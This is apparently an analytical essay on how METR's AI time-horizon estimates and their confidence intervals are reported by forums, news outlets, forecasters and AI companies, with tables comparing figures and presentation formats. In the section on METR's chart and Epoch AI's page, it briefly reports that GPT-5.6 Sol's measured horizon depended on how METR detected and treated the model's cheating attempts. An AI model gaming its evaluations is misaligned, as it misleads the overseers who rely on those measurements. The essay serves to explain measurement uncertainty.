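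| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 14.5 h (6 to 98 h) | Coast FM: the "latest results" | its width, in a quote from METR's Joel Becker | the mood went "from feverish to panicked" |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | about 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) | Cotra: about 12 h | yes | year-end forecast raised from 24 h to over 100 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 11.3 h (5 to 40 h) under the standard scoring | eWeek: 11.3 h, 71 h and over 270 h | yes | the result hinges on the scoring rule |
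| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | a TH2 estimate | Faisal: about a work week | no | growth continues, but judgment lags |

Leaving out the interval did more harm in some of these cases than in others. tdo's forum thread on GPT-5 contains both a weak and a sound use of a point estimate without an interval. GPT-5's horizon was only 1.25 times that of xAI's Grok 4. If both intervals extend about a factor of two either way, that lead is statistically significant only if the two models' errors are correlated at about 0.95 or higher.

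In a reply, another user called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes "strong evidence" against *AI 2027*, a scenario that had the figure reaching 4 hours by the end of 2025. The user didn't need an interval, because 4 hours is almost ten times 25 minutes and the known errors in 80% horizons are closer to a factor of two. The argument held up when METR put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 at 27 minutes in December 2025.

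### One announcement, opposite conclusions

That 27-minute figure, the 80% horizon, came from the same announcement as the 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. It was slightly below the 32 minutes METR had found for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a month earlier. A writer could therefore report either a record or no progress, depending on which horizon they quoted.

METR also warned readers not to take the interval's 20-hour upper end at face value, citing its staff's experience with the model, specific tasks and other benchmarks.

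Forum users drew firm conclusions anyway. One expected to lose a bet that horizons would level off before 8 hours, although the interval included 8 hours and so couldn't settle it. The May 2026 estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was much better evidence, because the lower end of its interval was 8.5 hours. Another user thought people were reading too much into the earlier jump and calculated from other benchmarks that the true figure was about 190 to 210 minutes. METR's larger suite soon gave 320 minutes, so the user's correction had moved the point estimate in the wrong direction.

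### News coverage

Coast FM published its story on February 25, 2026, five days after METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart and six days before METR corrected the estimate from 14.5 hours to 12. The correction is a poor reason to fault the story, since both estimates are well inside both confidence intervals and more than double the estimate for Opus 4.5. A bigger problem is that the story describes AI as getting "twice as good" about every seven months. The time people need for the tasks a model completes half the time doubles at that rate, but a task that takes people twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard.

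METR recorded the correction on its page, but news stories and podcasts usually stay unchanged, so old figures keep circulating. The podcast's estimate of 4 hours 50 minutes was out of date within the month, when METR released TH1.1.

Coverage of the November 2026 update left out the success rate as well as the interval. Faisal's headline is that AI "can now finish a week's worth of human work". If the underlying figure is a 50% horizon, the models fail about half of such tasks. With a slope like that of Opus 4.6, a model with a 40-hour horizon would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 4 hours. Omitting the success rate therefore changes the figure's meaning by a factor of ten, as much as omitting most of the intervals in the table does. Faisal does mention that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates and that few of its tasks require judgment.

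Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, gives no horizon for any model. It focuses on the difference between tasks that software can check and tasks that need judgment. It also reports the magazine's view that people often misinterpreted the original plot because its measures are complex. Leaving out the horizons avoids a misleading number, but readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

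Both articles report that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. The March 2025 paper found about seven months, while four months is close to the TH1.1 figure for models released since 2023. The mistake matters because the new doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that the pace has hardly changed if the earlier figure was four months, but that it has nearly doubled if the figure was seven. Neither comparison is fair, because the figures cover different periods.

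An interval wouldn't prevent every misreading. Transformer describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposting the METR graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That conclusion depends on how well results on software tasks carry over to other jobs, which METR's interval doesn't measure. Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called the graph "many people's first introduction" to the case for taking AI seriously.

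### Horizons from inside the companies

AI developers have started to publish their own figures for the length of task their models can do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate, so "a few days" can't be compared with a 50% or 80% horizon.

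In November, OpenAI published a second post titled *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

Naam used this post and Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model to compare internal 80% horizons with METR's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 9 minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Both figures describe work inside the companies, and OpenAI's tasks came from its own employees. METR's figures come from a fixed suite of tasks scored by software.

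A system can carry out some tasks that take a few days even if its 80% horizon is 16 minutes. Suppose the success rate on OpenAI's internal tasks falls with task length as slowly as it does for Opus 4.6 on METR's suite. A model with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would then have a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes and would complete about one in five tasks that take three working days. OpenAI could truthfully say that its system carries out such tasks, even though it fails most of them.

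Naam's comparison is indirect because METR didn't measure the horizons that Naam compares with OpenAI's and Google's. Naam extrapolated them from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The extrapolated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's, or roughly 9 hours and 6 hours respectively. The same method gave 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies a central estimate of 12 minutes instead of the adjusted 16.

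Doubling or halving an 80% horizon wouldn't close a 33-fold gap, so statistical uncertainty can't explain it. Differences in whose hours are counted might explain much of it. METR's human times are for people new to a project, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If OpenAI's times are for employees who already know the code, the same work would be assigned far fewer hours on OpenAI's scale, and the real gap could be about 2-fold to 7-fold.

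Some internal tasks may also be impossible or badly specified, an objection Naam lists and responds to. If a tenth of tasks are impossible, a model has to pass 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's, that cuts the 80% horizon by about two thirds. If a fifth of tasks are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon of any length.

Naam is probably right that METR's figures overstate what models do in everyday research, and METR says so too. But "33 times" is no more exact than the horizon estimates it is based on, and it shouldn't be used to convert one kind of horizon into the other.

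Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states its conclusion about research qualitatively. It reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. Short internal horizons are consistent with those findings, though a horizon doesn't measure acceleration. Naam criticizes Anthropic for publishing less detailed data than OpenAI, so there is no third internal figure to compare with these two.

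### METR's chart and Epoch AI's page

The forum critics who called METR's intervals too wide in April 2026 also complained that its chart cut off the top of the interval for Opus 4.6. They argued that this misled readers by hiding that the model might be a year ahead of the trend. Their figure is roughly right, since the upper end, 66 hours, is about two and a half doublings above the point estimate, or more than ten months of progress at 4.3 months per doubling. Cropping also hides that the interval's upper arm is twice as long as its lower one on a logarithmic axis.

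The METR staff member who replied to them didn't address the point about cropping, but accepted that Opus 4.6's real horizon was beyond what METR could accurately measure with TH1.1. A month later, METR added its notice about measurements above 16 hours.

Extending the axis would have only partly solved the problem. A bar that ends at 66 hours looks like a measured limit, but the data don't set a firm one. An arrow pointing off the top of the chart, with a label explaining it, would have been more accurate than the chart with or without the extended axis.

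METR's page also shows each model's success curve without intervals, as METR notes in the caption. The chart also leaves out some models. In May 2026, METR had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it tells readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. "The longest horizon METR has published" is therefore a safer phrase than "the longest horizon of any model".

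Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, takes its figures directly from METR. The text of its page, *METR Time Horizons* (also the title of the forum post discussed earlier), doesn't mention intervals. The page's summary describes a model's result as based on "the longest task that the model can complete", so someone who reads only the summary would take the horizon for a maximum. This is wrong, since Opus 4.5 completes some tasks longer than its horizon and fails many shorter ones. Further down, the page correctly explains that the horizon is where a fitted curve crosses 50%.

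METR was more careful with GPT-5.6 Sol, warning in its summary of the pre-release tests that the measurement "depends heavily on our detection and treatment of cheating attempts" (METR, 2026). It published the summary under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI's communications and legal teams the right to review and approve it. eWeek put the same warning in its headline, which shows that a news outlet can convey this kind of uncertainty when the evaluator puts it first.

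### Was Cotra right to revise her forecast?

Cotra's March 2026 post is the most careful citation in the table. She gave the interval for Opus 4.6 and did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but she still concluded from it that her January forecast was much too low.

Her January forecast started from the long-run trend, which pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours. If the 24-hour forecast had been on track, the best horizon in early February would have been about 7 hours, which is inside the interval for Opus 4.6. If the redraws below the point estimate roughly follow half of a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, about a tenth of those redraws gave a horizon under 7 hours. The estimate was therefore some evidence against her forecast but didn't rule it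 out.

The table shows where horizons would be after ten more months, for different starting points and doubling times. The middle row uses Alexander Barry's correction for noise in the human times.

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 2.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 h (lower end) | 14 h | 27 h | 58 h |
| 7 h 38 min (corrected for noise) | 21 h | 38 h | 83 h |
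| 12 h (point estimate) | 32 h | 60 h | 131 h |

Seven of the nine results are above 24 hours, so Cotra was justified in giving up the 24-hour figure. Only one is above 100 hours. To reach 100 hours, the horizon would have to double every 3.3 months starting from 12 hours, or every 2.4 months starting from the lower end.

Cotra needed other evidence to go as high as 100 hours. Some came from METR's suite, where Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She also cited AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler and converted a large game to run on a different system, each of which would take a person weeks or months. But she noted that these projects were unusually well specified, more so than METR's tasks. This makes them weaker evidence for her forecast, which was about METR's kind of task.

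If GPT-6 Astra's "work week" means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the result so far is between her two forecasts. It is well above her January median of 24 hours, level with her January 80th percentile, and less than half of her second forecast of 100 hours. That doesn't refute the second forecast, because METR measured GPT-6 Astra on a different suite, and a factor of two and a half is smaller than the error in many of the 2026 estimates. Still, the result seems to support raising the forecast above 24 hours more than it supports 100 hours.

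### The case for a single number

"About five hours" fits in a headline, and most readers will remember it. A range of 2 to 20 hours is harder to picture, and without a best guess, readers can't tell whether the model's time horizon is more likely to be near 2 hours or near 20. Values near the middle of the interval are also better supported than those at the ends, so the point estimate is normally the best choice for someone who has to plan around one number.

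Point estimates have also held up fairly well. When METR moved from the TH1 task suite to TH1.1, its estimate for Opus 4.5 changed by only 11%, although the upper end of the old interval was eleven times the lower end. METR listed old and new estimates for seven models, and five of them changed by less than a third. Some of this agreement may come from tasks the two suites share, but the point estimates were still clearly informative.

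This argument supports citing "about 5 hours" but gives little support for "4 hours 49 minutes", which suggests that METR could tell 289 minutes from 290. The argument is also weaker when a claim depends on the size of the error, such as a claim that one model leads another.

Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that "the most famous chart in AI might be obsolete soon". The point estimate may already be misleading for models near the upper end of the range a task suite can measure.

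### Which format would have helped?

The table shows how three of METR's results would look in four other formats. The ratios are approximate and assume a correlation of 0.7 between the models' errors.

| Format | Opus 4.5, December 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval first | 2 to 20 h, probably about 5 h | 6 to 98 h, probably about 15 h | 8.5 to 55 h, probably 16 h or more |
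| Lower bound only | at least 1 h 49 min | at least 6 h | at least 8.5 h |
| No figure above 16 h | 2 to over 16 h | 6 to over 16 h | 8.5 to over 16 h |
| Interval for the difference | about 1 to 6 times GPT-5 | 1.4 to 13 times Opus 4.5 | 0.3 to 3 times Opus 4.6 |

Putting the interval before the point estimate would have made it clear that the March correction was minor. Readers who had seen "6 to 98 hours" would not have been surprised by "5.3 to 66 hours". The forum user with the 8-hour bet would also have seen that Opus 4.5 hadn't settled the bet. The drawback is that people may remember the upper bound of 98 hours, which is less reliable than the lower bound or the point estimate.

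One forum commenter suggested that METR print a narrower interval, which would make the range look tidier. For the corrected Opus 4.6 estimate, an interval containing the middle 68% of redraws would run from about 8 to 29 hours. It would add no information, and even if the rest of the method were right, it would miss the true horizon about a third of the time.

A lower bound is the most stable number for the strongest models. The correction reduced the lower bound for Opus 4.6 from 6 to 5.3 hours, while the upper bound fell by 32 hours. A lower bound would suit claims that a model has passed some level of ability. But it would be dangerous in a safety report, since only the upper bound can support a claim that a model is below a risk threshold. Readers might also drop the words "at least". For Mythos Preview, they would then mistake the lower bound of 8.5 hours for the estimate, which is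 about twice as high in METR's own figures.

If METR had published no figures above 16 hours, people would not have been able to cite the 98 hours, or the 71 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR partly applied this limit to Mythos Preview, giving the point estimate as "at least 16 hours" but still publishing an upper end of 55 hours. Once several models pass the limit, though, they would all get the same label, and the chart would stop showing progress until METR had a suite with longer tasks.

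News stories about a new model usually compare it with the last one, and that comparison requires a confidence interval for the difference between the two models' time horizons. Such intervals would have shown that Opus 4.6 was probably a real advance on Opus 4.5, even though their individual intervals overlap, and that METR's results couldn't distinguish Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6. They would also have given tdo less reason to rank GPT-5 above Grok 4. METR would have to publish these intervals itself.

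Showing alternative fits together would have helped most with errors that the interval doesn't cover. For Opus 4.6, METR could have printed its own estimate of 12 hours beside the 8 hours 20 minutes from a shared slope and the 7 hours 38 minutes after the noise correction. Readers would have seen that reasonable changes to the method mostly lower the estimate. METR could also add the diagnostic plots that Nguyen and Fithian recommend. Neither would fit in a headline, and a list of alternatives lets people choose the number they like. With GPT-5.6 Sol, someone who wanted a dramatic figure could quote only the 270-hour estimate.

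For most news stories, a rounded estimate followed by its interval would be enough. A story about one model's lead over another would also need the interval for the difference between their estimates. The success rate and the kind of task matter just as much. A headline writer could say that AI succeeds about half the time on software tasks that would take a person roughly a week, instead of "AI can now finish a week's worth of human work".
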